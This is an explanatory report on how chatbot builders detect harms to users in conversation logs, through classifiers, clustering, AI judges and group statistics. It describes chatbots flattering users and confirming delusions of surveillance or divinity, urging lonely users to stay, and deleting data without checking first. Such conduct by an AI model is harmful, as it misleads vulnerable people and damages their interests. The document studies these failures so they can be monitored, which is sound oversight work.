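The method therefore works well for near misses but badly for people whose distress the classifier does not detect at all. Those people may have something in common, such as a language the classifier handles poorly, and a small group could then be almost absent from the count. Others may show only faint signs of distress in each conversation. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses when a serious concern arises. OpenAI designed them to improve replies, but similar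 notes could in principle also help a classifier count cases.

### Counting risky replies

OpenAI bases its prevalence estimates on users' messages, but in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft base their counts on the chatbot's replies. They argue that a company can't observe psychological harm in its logs, because the harm depends on the user's circumstances and may take many conversations to develop. The logs do contain every reply, and replies are the part of the conversation the company can most directly change.

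The team chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, could be defined narrowly, and gave a detector enough evidence in a single reply. In four of them, the chatbot claims to be conscious, to have lived a human life, to have a body, or to feel emotions. In the other four, it urges the user to stay because it would otherwise be lonely, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with the user whatever happens, or helps the user spy on someone. The definitions include exceptions, so "I'm happy to help" does not count as claiming an emotion, although "I miss you" does.

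Few labelled examples of such replies existed, so the team generated its own. For each behaviour, software wrote 700 single prompts and 300 longer scenarios designed to provoke it, and sent them to several commercial models. An AI judge then checked every reply for all eight behaviours, voting three times on each. The team used a different judge for the spying category because the first did not reliably return verdicts. This produced 47,062 replies with 373,873 labels, of which 2.7% were positive. One human annotator checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with the judge on 92.4% of them, ranging from 83.1% to 98.9% by behaviour.

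Akpinar and colleagues then built a cascade, a detector with two stages. The first stage, which takes little compute, converts a reply into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning and uses a weighted sum of them to estimate how likely each behaviour is. The team set the threshold for this estimate low enough to catch at least 90% of the positive cases in a development sample. Only replies that meet the threshold go to the second stage, the AI judge, and the cascade flags a reply only if the judge agrees.

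On human-labelled replies held back for testing, the cascade had an average precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.76. The judge alone had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.78, so the cascade raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more cases. It also needed 73% fewer calls to the judge. Every detector did worst on claims of emotion, where politeness is hard to distinguish from an expression of feeling.

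The cascade reduces the number of judging calls more when the behaviour is rare. The team ran its detectors on 10,066 replies from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with two older OpenAI models. Judging each reply three times for each of eight behaviours would take about 242,000 calls. The cascade cut that by 97.1%, to about 7,000.

The flag rates on WildChat are harder to trust. The cascade flagged at least one behaviour in 1.5% of replies, while the judge alone flagged 0.4%. Since the cascade flags a reply only when the judge also flags it, its rate should not be higher than the judge's. The judge's output varies a little from run to run, but not enough to explain a nearly fourfold gap. Anyone planning to use these rates as a baseline should check them first.

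### Results on conversations about delusions

The team also ran the cascade on 6,237 replies from 705 conversations in *DelusionEval*, a dataset drawn from people whose chats with language models showed delusion-linked behaviour. It flagged 14.9% of the replies, about ten times the WildChat rate. This comparison is rough because *DelusionEval* contains stretches of conversation selected for the frequency of such behaviour. Its rate therefore does not estimate how often chatbots behave this way with delusional users in general.

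The flags also came in clusters. After the chatbot urged a user to stay for the chatbot's sake, it was 7.3 times as likely as usual to do so again in its next reply. For claims of emotion, the figure was about 3.6. Different behaviours appeared together in the same reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as they would if they were independent. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a builder should add up flags over a whole conversation, because a single flag means little. But if some conversations contain many flags and most contain none, one flag will often follow another even when they fall at random within each conversation, so the clusters do not prove that the behaviour escalates.

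The cascade's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, varied with the data. In a small public set of 177 replies from the same research on delusions, a human check found a precision of 96.6%. The team also tested the cascade on excerpts from Replika, a companion chatbot, that users had posted on Reddit. It drew a stratified sample of 100 flags, labelled them by hand and weighted the results. Precision was about 76% for the cascade and 38% for the first stage alone, with wide margins of error.

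The Replika excerpts also exposed a problem with the definition. When the AI judge worked alone, it flagged 26.7% of the replies as claims to have a body. Most of those replies contained role-play-style stage directions between asterisks, such as a hug or a smile. The team had left role-play out of its training data and could not tell whether the judge was right to flag it. A builder whose users role-play a lot could get a very different count depending on whether it treats role-play as a claim to have a body.

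The cascade's recall on real conversations is unknown, because the team checked flagged replies but not a representative sample of the rest. Nearly all the training labels came from language models, and the human labels rest on one person's judgement, so no one has measured how much people would disagree. Some behaviours had only a few positive examples in the test. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests 26 language models for undesirable behaviour towards users, and its ranking of them hardly changed when a different model did the judging. That is some reassurance about AI judges, but two judges can rank chatbots identically even if one flags twice as many replies as the other, and they would then produce different counts.

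### Is behaviour too weak a proxy for harm?

A critic could object that these methods count sentences rather than measure suffering. Many people enjoy an affectionate companion chatbot and know that it is a chatbot. A builder that treats every "I miss you" as harm will overstate the problem and may spoil something its users value. Akpinar and colleagues accept much of this objection. They describe a flag as a risk factor and leave open which behaviours contribute to harm.

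*EUDAIMONIA* cites some evidence linking chatbots' claims of sentience to psychological harm. In research by Moore and colleagues, chatbots made these claims much more often in longer conversations with users who reported such harm. This could be because the claims did damage, or because people who were already unwell talked for longer and kept asking the chatbot whether it was conscious.

The more serious weakness is that the eight behaviours leave out some harms. A chatbot could give dieting tips to someone with an eating disorder, overlook a hint about suicide, or praise a bad business idea without promising to agree with the next one, and still show none of the eight. A builder that tracked only these behaviours could report steady improvement while those harms continued. Training a model to avoid the flagged phrases might also lower the count without making anyone safer.

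The proxy is still useful to a builder that wants to know whether an update has made its chatbot more manipulative, because it can show a change within days and does not require anyone to diagnose users. It is not good enough on its own to estimate how many people are being harmed. Combining the two kinds of count would give a better estimate. A builder could measure how often the chatbot claims to be conscious when talking to users who show signs of psychosis, for whom the claim is most likely to be dangerous. That would mean analysing what users write, which the Microsoft team was trying to avoid.

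Only a study that follows people over time could establish which patterns of replies predict harm, and Akpinar and colleagues call this the most important next step. The rarity of the harm makes such a study difficult, too. If the 981 people in the month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, fewer than one of them, on average, would have shown signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. To include enough such people to detect an effect, a study would probably have to recruit them deliberately, perhaps by inviting users whom a classifier had already flagged.

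## How can a harm nobody anticipated be found in conversation logs?

A classifier built to detect suicidal intent will not detect that a chatbot is persuading some users that they have made a discovery the authorities are hiding. To find such a pattern in the logs, a developer needs a search that does not start from a description of the harm. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published such a method. Anthropic's groups conversations by content so an analyst can see what kinds there are. OpenAI's picks out conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and looks for what the chatbot did wrong.

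### Grouping conversations by content

Software that groups texts by meaning already existed when Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, applied it to millions of conversations with Claude. Their system, Clio, works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user asked for, leaving out private details. An ordinary program records simpler attributes, such as the number of turns.
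2. Another program converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Answers with similar meanings get nearby positions.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the positions into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats the last two operations until little changes. The analyst chooses k, which can run to many thousands.
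4. A language model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
5. The model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start at "Writing assistance" and work down to "Assistance writing a dark comedy". The analyst can also colour a map of the clusters by another attribute, such as language.

The question in step 1 largely determines which harms can show up. If the question is what the user wanted, the conversations about hidden discoveries will probably be scattered across physics, medicine and ancient history, grouped with homework questions. If the question is how the chatbot responded to the user's beliefs, they are more likely to end up together. So the analyst has to choose a question whose answers would reflect the harm, but doesn't have to name the harm in advance.

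To test Clio, the team had a model write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about worrying subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. These results are good, but each subject made up roughly a twentieth of the data, so they don't show whether Clio can find a pattern that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

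Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. A summary could also omit a student's remark, made in the middle of an essay, about not having eaten for two days.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, nearly all of it for the first step. At that rate, 100 million conversations would cost about $49,000. The estimate assumes that conversations average about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. The long conversations in which delusions tend to develop would cost far more to analyse.

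### Clio's safety uses

Anthropic has used Clio for safety, mostly to catch people misusing Claude. Clio exposed coordinated abuse, such as a network of accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the cluster stood out. Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected surprises, including at the launch of Claude's ability to operate a computer and in the months before the 2024 US election. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account of the system, explains that the company takes no automatic action against users because of a cluster, and that authorised staff review the accounts first.

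The third use was to check Anthropic's existing classifiers. A model rated how concerning 500,000 conversations were on a scale of 1 to 5, and the team compared each cluster's average score with how often the classifiers flagged its conversations. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Clusters where the two disagreed revealed the kinds of mistakes the classifiers made. The classifiers flagged too many requests for help with résumés and too many discussions of monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

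This comparison could also help find harm to users. For example, it might reveal that a self-harm classifier detects direct statements but misses the slang of one online community. This works only if the scoring model recognises the slang, because the comparison will not pick out a conversation that neither program flags as concerning.

### Rare patterns in large clusters

Clustering can hide rare patterns. Suppose an analyst sorts one million conversations into 10,000 clusters of about 100 each. A pattern that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 will appear about ten times. The k-means algorithm reduces the total squared distance between conversations and their cluster centres, and giving those ten conversations their own centre usually reduces the total very little. They will probably join a larger nearby cluster, under a title that describes the other conversations in it. Tamkin and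 colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare patterns. In its research studies, Anthropic also merges or drops clusters below a minimum size to protect privacy, though it waives the minimum for safety investigations.

Analysing ten million conversations would produce about 100 examples of the harm and cost roughly $5,000, so money is not the main obstacle. The examples must also end up in the same cluster, which is more likely if the analyst first filters out most ordinary conversations.

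In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for three broad problems: the chatbot might distort the user's beliefs about reality, make moral judgements for the user, or take over personal decisions. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The researchers then used Clio to cluster descriptions of the behaviour in the conversations rated moderate or severe.

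For distorted beliefs, about 7,200 conversations produced 132 clusters. In one, the chatbot treated technical glitches and chance meetings as proof that the user was under surveillance, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it agreed that users were prophets or divine beings. A third cluster contained about 50 instances in which users had come to believe such things, and many appeared to have acted on these beliefs, for example by ending relationships. That is about one in 30,000 of the 1.5 million conversations, so filtering revealed a fairly rare pattern.

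Clustering also exposed a mistake in the ratings that a simple count would not have shown. The team had defined a category for users who treat the chatbot as their master, but the larger model also put the reverse in it, including users who made the chatbot call them "Master".

More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale a model can meet that standard while rating every moderate case as severe. The small model also lost slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations. Filtering requires a rough idea of the harm as well. Sharma and colleagues had to suspect that chatbots might distort beliefs, though they did not need to know about persecution stories. Their filter would probably have removed clumsy answers in Sindhi before the clustering stage.

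### Starting from the user's reaction

OpenAI's method relies on clues that users give without meaning to. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, and looked for signs that the user was becoming more upset or discouraged. For each sign, a judge assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might have caused the change, and supported its answer with quotations. Software then grouped similar answers to show which faults recurred.

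In one case, a user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where its centre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources and named a different earthquake. When the user questioned this several times, it insisted that there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the area. In another, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either a few cells or whole rows. Without checking or suggesting a backup, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user lost all the data. A judge that saw only the code might have missed the mistake, which became apparent only when the user came back annoyed.

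Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. This makes worsening mood a modestly useful signal. Suppose, for illustration, that mood worsens in 5% of one million conversations, and that 2% of those contain a breach, compared with 1% of the rest. The judges would find 1,000 breaches in the 50,000 conversations with worsening mood, and the other 950,000 would contain 9,500 more. Checking only the first group would roughly halve the number of conversations read for each breach found, but it would miss about nine breaches in ten.

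The clusters also reproduced differences between models that OpenAI already knew about, such as GPT-5's tone being less colloquial than GPT-4o's. Sheahan treats this as a sanity check, since nobody had told the judges what to look for. This is reassuring, but large numbers of users had already noticed these differences and discussed them in public. A harder test would be to find a fault that affected a few thousand people and that OpenAI learned of only from the clusters. The published examples are mostly everyday failures, and none is identified as a fault of this kind.

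### Harms that leave no complaint

People who believe a chatbot has confirmed that they are geniuses are unlikely to sound discouraged. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up, as were those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief.

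Users gave ratings well below average when they had let the chatbot make a personal decision and showed signs of having acted against their own values. They often expressed regret, for example after sending a former partner a message that Claude had drafted. A search for worsening mood could therefore find many people who regretted a message but miss most of those who were happy in a delusion. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, so the exact shares may not hold for everyone, but one would expect this contrast.

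A builder could adapt Sheahan's method by also looking for steeply rising excitement. In most of the clusters about distorted beliefs, the distortion grew during the conversation, so the judges would have a change to detect. They would also flag many people who were excited about a holiday or a new job, and would have to assess whether the chatbot had given the user good reason for the excitement.

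Other users leave without explanation. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to assess 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. Claude found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were plainly visible from the user's reaction, and the rest were mixed. The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops abruptly without explanation.

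The 79% figure needs careful interpretation because in 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no opportunity to complain. Among longer conversations, half of the failures were invisible. A silent exit is also ambiguous, because satisfied users leave without comment too. Most of these failures were problems such as confident wrong answers and misread requests, not serious harm. But the result does show a limit of OpenAI's method, since a judge needs at least two messages from a user to see a change of mood.

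Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message conversations again. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is encouraging. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost guaranteed because no user read the new replies or had a chance to react to them.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

Both methods depend on a language model to identify what matters. If the model treats a false claim about a medicine as true, it may approve a chatbot's reply that repeats the claim, particularly if the two models had similar training. A judge that tends to flatter users may also fail to flag flattery in a chatbot's replies.

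Newer models are better at judging conversations for faults. Sheahan tested three OpenAI models on a mix of real conversations and ones that human testers had created, in which experts had rated the severity of each fault. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 better than o1, both at finding real faults without false alarms and at rating their severity. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, had not been capable enough for this kind of audit. But the test replies came from GPT-4o and GPT-5, so GPT-5 was judging some of its own replies. The test also could not reveal faults that the experts had missed.

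Potts and Sudhof had an easier task because their judge was much more capable than the 2023 and 2024 models it assessed. They point out that a company monitoring its best current model does not have this advantage. Their two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on the type of failure in 86% of cases when they read the conversations directly. Agreement rose to 94% when they read a short report listing signals such as "user expresses frustration". Some of that increase is unsurprising, since both judges read the same report and had helped to produce it. The judges could also agree because they make the same mistake.

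A judge from another developer may miss different harms, but using one could mean sending private conversations to a competitor. People can also read a random sample of conversations. As with testing before release, though, a small sample will probably contain no cases of a rare harm.

### From a suspicious cluster to a confirmed harm

Anthropic has learned more about misleading clusters since 2024. In 2026, it renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and ran a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers received clusters and counts, but not the conversations themselves. Anthropic (2026) reports that results depended heavily on how a question was worded, and that errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers had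 tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users, who use it for different kinds of work. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how a cluster can describe a problem that does not exist. If researchers ask the model what Claude did wrong in each conversation, it will name a fault even when there is none. The cluster titles then exaggerate, so that agreeing with a user becomes "uncritical sycophancy", partly because the prompt encourages clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. The 2024 accuracy figures do not apply here because they measured how well Clio identified topics, not how well it judged Claude's behaviour or a user's feelings. Anthropic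 advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", and to use classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is.

An alarming cluster is therefore a reason to investigate. Authorised reviewers should first read some of the original conversations to see whether the cluster's title fits. If it does, they need to write a definition of the harm precise enough for other people to apply.

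Finding an unanticipated harm in conversation logs can take a lot of work. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues obtained the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, 391,562 messages in all. Five researchers read samples from all the logs then available and three logs in full. The team, which included a psychiatrist, drafted 53 categories of behaviour and eventually reduced them to 28. Each category had a written description and up to 12 examples of messages that did or did not fit, with reasons. Then, over three rounds, the researchers and a language model labelled the same messages, and the team rewrote the definitions where the labels differed.

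On a sample of 560 messages, the model's agreement with the researchers was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers' agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.61. The model flagged signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, but without a comparison group this doesn't show that sycophancy was more common in these conversations than in harmless ones. The validation messages also came from the same 19 people, so the definitions might work less well on other people's messages.

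An analyst should test a finished definition on conversations that weren't used to discover it. Suppose the analyst compares complaints in 5,000 clusters before and after an update, and picks out every cluster with a rise that would occur by chance only 1% of the time. Even if the update changed nothing, about 50 clusters would qualify. If the analyst then tested those 50 on new conversations, fewer than one would pass by chance on average. This second test needs a classifier that applies the written definition the same way each time, rather than a new round of clustering, because two runs produce different clusters even on the same data.

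A pattern that passes this test is real, but it may not be harmful. Logs sometimes contain evidence of harm. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, often along with signs that the user had acted on it. They think this is probably a minimum, since people may act on a belief without telling the chatbot. Other evidence has to come from outside the logs. For some of Moore's participants, journalists had investigated and confirmed the events described in the chats.

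Even then, the person might have become delusional without the chatbot. The builder could test this by correcting the suspected behaviour for a random half of users and checking whether signs of harm become rarer among them. If the pattern affects one user in 10,000, the experiment would need millions of people, and half of them would keep using a version the builder already suspects of causing harm.

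Outsiders can rarely check any of this. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, on the companies' reports about how people use their chatbots: "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Anthropic's pilot let outsiders choose the questions, but Anthropic still ran the analysis and reviewed every cluster before releasing it.

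## How can a builder tell that one group fares worse?

A builder who has a definition of a harm and a classifier for it can compare failure rates between groups, but a small group may have too few failures for the comparison to be reliable, even in a large sample. In a random sample of one million conversations, a group that accounts for 0.1% of use contributes only about 1,000. If the chatbot fails this group in 0.2% of conversations and everyone else in 0.1%, the builder should expect two failures where an average group of that size would have one. Two failures wouldn't show that the group fares worse, because a group that was no worse off than anyone else would have two or more about 26% of the time. The builder could also miss the problem entirely, since a group that does fare twice as badly would have no failures in about one sample in seven.

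### How many conversations a comparison needs

Statisticians plan such a comparison by choosing two error rates. At a 5% significance level, the builder will see a difference in 5% of the comparisons where none exists. With 80% power, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of conversations needed from each group is then roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

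where 7.85 follows from the two chosen error rates. Telling 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500 conversations per group. A tenfold gap, 1% against 0.1%, takes just over 1,000, so a random sample of one million could expose a disaster in this group but not a doubling.

Collecting 23,500 of the group's conversations by random sampling would mean sampling 23.5 million in total. The builder can sample far fewer by oversampling the group, which means taking a large share of its conversations and a small share of everyone else's. Other users' conversations are so plentiful that the builder can measure their failure rate almost exactly, which reduces the number needed from the small group to around 10,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the group produces 100,000 daily, which is more than enough if the builder can identify them.

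Conversations from one person tend to resemble each other, so 10,000 conversations from 200 people are weaker evidence than 10,000 from 10,000 people. The classifier may also make more mistakes on one group than another. If its specificity is 99.9% for most users but 99.8% for people who write in a certain dialect, the extra false alarms alone will create a gap of 0.1 percentage points, as large as the real gap in the example. Experts therefore need to check a sample from each group separately.

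### Testing many groups at once

A builder looking for unforeseen harms usually doesn't know in advance which group to check, so it checks many. Splitting users by country, language, age band and type of use easily produces 1,000 groups. Even if the chatbot serves all of them equally well, testing each group at the 5% level will produce about 50 false positives.

The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so that a group is flagged only if its difference is significant at 0.005%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real differences. Controlling the false discovery rate is a compromise that allows some false alarms but limits their average share among the flagged groups, for example to 5%.

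The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, starts from each group's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the group did not really differ. With 1,000 groups, the builder sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/1,000, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The builder then finds the last p-value below its limit and flags the group it belongs to, along with every group earlier in the list. If this produces 17 flags, the cutoff is 17 × 0.05/1,000, or 0.00085. Among 1,000 groups with no real difference, about 0.85 would fall below that cutoff by chance, on average, so roughly one of the 17 flags is likely to be false.

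With the correction, the builder needs more data. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 groups really fare worse, and the builder has enough conversations to detect each with 80% power if it doesn't correct. It would then find about 16 of them, along with 49 false alarms. Correcting would remove almost all the false alarms, but the builder would find only three or four of the 20. To find 16 again, it would need about 52,000 conversations per group instead of 23,500. An alternative that needs less data is to treat uncorrected flags as leads and test them again on new conversations, as with suspicious clusters.

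### An audit of replies to distressed users

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, faced both of these problems. They asked how chatbots reply to users in distress and whether the replies depend on who the user is. They had 386 conversations between GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and 110 study participants, who chatted weekly for four weeks with a version that remembered earlier sessions. They also had 145 transcripts donated by users of the companion services Character.AI and Replika. The Replika data shows why counting messages can mislead. Its 26,492 messages came from 47 conversations, a few of them very long, so the team treated its sample size as 47.

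An AI judge sorted each user message into one of five states, such as distress with an outside cause or internal distress, and each reply into one of seven types, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement with a belief. Its labels matched those of two human annotators about as closely as the annotators' labels matched each other. The team then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply in each state, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would best explain a series of choices. On new conversations, these estimates were about as accurate overall as simple proportions.

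When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 gave advice 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because the transcripts covered 112 different characters. The three sets of users also differed, so these gaps can't be attributed to the chatbots alone.

GPT-4.1 was the only model that could be followed over time. Over the four weeks, the share of its replies that asked a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week for users in internal distress and 6.5 for users whose distress had an outside cause. For internal distress, the share of replies that set a boundary, referred the user elsewhere or pushed back rose by almost 4 points a week, but only 8% of these replies challenged what the user had said. The mix of user states barely changed,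 so a shift in how often users were distressed doesn't explain the trend.

Chu and colleagues see this as a gradual withdrawal from people who need attention. It might also be partly benign, since a chatbot that remembers last week's answers needs to ask less. The team analysed replies but not how participants felt afterwards, so the audit can't show which explanation is right.

The comparisons between groups are less certain. The team split users by psychological risk (depression, anxiety and loneliness), attachment to the chatbot, gender, age and subject of conversation, which gave 518 comparisons with enough data to test. Chance alone would make about 26 of those look significant at the 5% level. Twelve sizeable differences remained significant after the team controlled the false discovery rate. For example, when users described distress with an outside cause, GPT-4.1 asked high-risk users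 follow-up questions 27 points less often than low-risk users.

Only five differences passed a stricter test that limits the chance of even one false alarm, and all five related to the topic of the conversation. For example, Character.AI gave much less advice in personal conversations than in conversations about coding, which is little cause for concern. So the finding about high-risk users justifies a larger study but is not yet established.

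Failure rates depend strongly on subject matter, which complicates other comparisons too. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of medical conversations and 0.05% of others. A group that devotes 16% of its conversations to medical questions will have about twice the failure rate of a group that devotes 5%, even though the chatbot treats both identically. Comparing the groups within each subject would remove the gap and help the builder trace the fault to the medical answers. But the chatbot still fails the first group about twice as often, so the builder should keep the raw rates as well.

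### The heaviest users

A chatbot's heaviest users are the easiest group to identify, because the logs show how much each account is used. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two studies in which heavy users differed noticeably from other users.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 classifiers for emotional cues on more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them. The cues included signs of loneliness, requests for support and the chatbot's use of pet names. The team oversampled heavy users. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users of Advanced Voice Mode, a spoken version of ChatGPT, on any day joined the heavy group and stayed in it. The team compared this group with randomly chosen voice users.

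Even among heavy users, emotional use was concentrated in a minority. In a group of about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, most triggered a typical classifier never or rarely, for instance in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered it regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues warn that effects on so few people may not show up in averages or samples of the whole platform.

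The team also surveyed 4,076 users, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often. The cues therefore seem to reflect something about how people feel, but an emotional cue is not itself a harm, and the heavy users' survey answers differed only slightly from the comparison group's.

The second study was the month-long trial of 981 people mentioned earlier. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They asked everyone to chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes, but the heaviest user spent almost 28.

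Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, socialised less with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after adjusting for their starting levels. The overall relationship was weak. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.22, so time spent accounted for about 5% of the variation. The changes were clearest among the heaviest users. When Phang and colleagues divided the participants into tenths by total use, the top tenths had statistically significant falls in socialising and rises in dependence, though each tenth contained only about 98 people.

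The trial assigned people to a type of chatbot, not to an amount of use, so it doesn't show that heavy use caused these changes. People who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot more, but the correlation was weak (−0.09). Participants became slightly less lonely on average, but the trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the change.

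The trial also found differences by personal traits. Women socialised less than men at the end. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier, and those who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent. Older participants were also more dependent, but the participants' average age was 40, so the trial offers little evidence about teenagers. Fang and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory. Testing five traits against four outcomes makes 20 comparisons, one of which should look significant by chance. Most of these results had p-values of about 0.001 or less and would stay significant after a strict correction for 20 comparisons, but the age result might not, because the team reports its p-value only as below 0.01.

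### Finding out who belongs to a group

The trial's participants filled in questionnaires about their age, gender and habits. A builder working from logs usually knows much less. Phang and colleagues note that ChatGPT did not collect users' gender or their earlier experience with AI. There are several ways to fill such gaps, each with its own errors:

| Source of information | Typical errors | Intrusion |
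|---|---|---|
| The user's own statement, such as a date of birth | People lie or leave it blank, and the builder has never asked about most traits | Low if optional, high if the builder demands proof |
| The language of the messages | Misses people who write in their second language | Low |
| Volunteers who answer surveys or donate chats | They may differ from other users, and there are few of them | Often detailed, but with consent |
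| Clues in what the user writes | The clue may concern somebody else | High, because the user may never have chosen to reveal the trait |
| Patterns of use, such as times of day | Unusual users look like members of the group | High, and hard for the user to notice |

Combining data sources quickly shrinks the sample. Of the 4,076 people who answered Phang and colleagues' survey, only about 400 also had enough conversations in English for the team to compare their answers with their chats. The team left out conversations in other languages, so any harm that occurs mainly in Spanish or Hindi could not have appeared in its results.

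Inferring a trait from text is hard because the same clue can fit different people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that judges from a conversation alone whether the user is under 18 (*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*). A mention of homework may come from a pupil, but also from a parent or an adult remembering school, so the system has to link each clue to the current speaker and quote the words it relies on. It is meant to run only when the user's age matters to the request. The researchers point out that running it too widely profiles people unnecessarily, but it can miss minors who need protection if it runs too narrowly.

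On a benchmark of 8,328 Chinese dialogues, the system raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 6.4 percentage points over simply asking the same kind of model. But the dialogues were synthetic, and half of those in the test set represented minors. On a service where minors are a small share of users, precision would probably be lower. The system's "adult" group also includes every user for whom it had too little evidence to judge age.

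Errors like these can hide a difference in failure rates when the group is small. Suppose that 0.1% of users belong to a group, and that a classifier identifies them with the same recall and specificity as in the first self-harm example, so that only about 8% of the people it labels are members. If members have a failure rate of 0.2% and others 0.1%, the labelled group will have a rate of about 0.108%. Detecting the difference between 0.108% and 0.1% would take about 2.4 million conversations per group, a hundred times as many as with perfect labels.

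### Age prediction

Minors are a much larger group, so inference is more likely to work for them. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026 and said that using the system would help it learn which signals improve accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals include general topics of conversation, the times of day when someone is active and the age of the account. The prediction can override the date of birth a user has given. Accounts that appear to belong to minors move to ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections. An adult placed there by mistake can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

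ChatGPT's age-detection system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. With about 100 million under-age users a week, that would be 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, adults stuck in the teen version, some of whom saw the demand for proof of age as an invasion of privacy. These adults have a reason to correct the mistake, but a 15-year-old with the adult version usually doesn't, so users will leave most errors of that kind uncorrected.

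Misclassifying users by age can make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a service has 100 million minors and 800 million adults, and misclassifies 12% of the minors and an assumed 5% of the adults. If the true failure rates are 0.2% for minors and 0.1% for adults, the measured rates will be about 0.17% and 0.10%. The builder can still find the gap, but needs about 47,000 conversations per group, twice as many as with correct labels.

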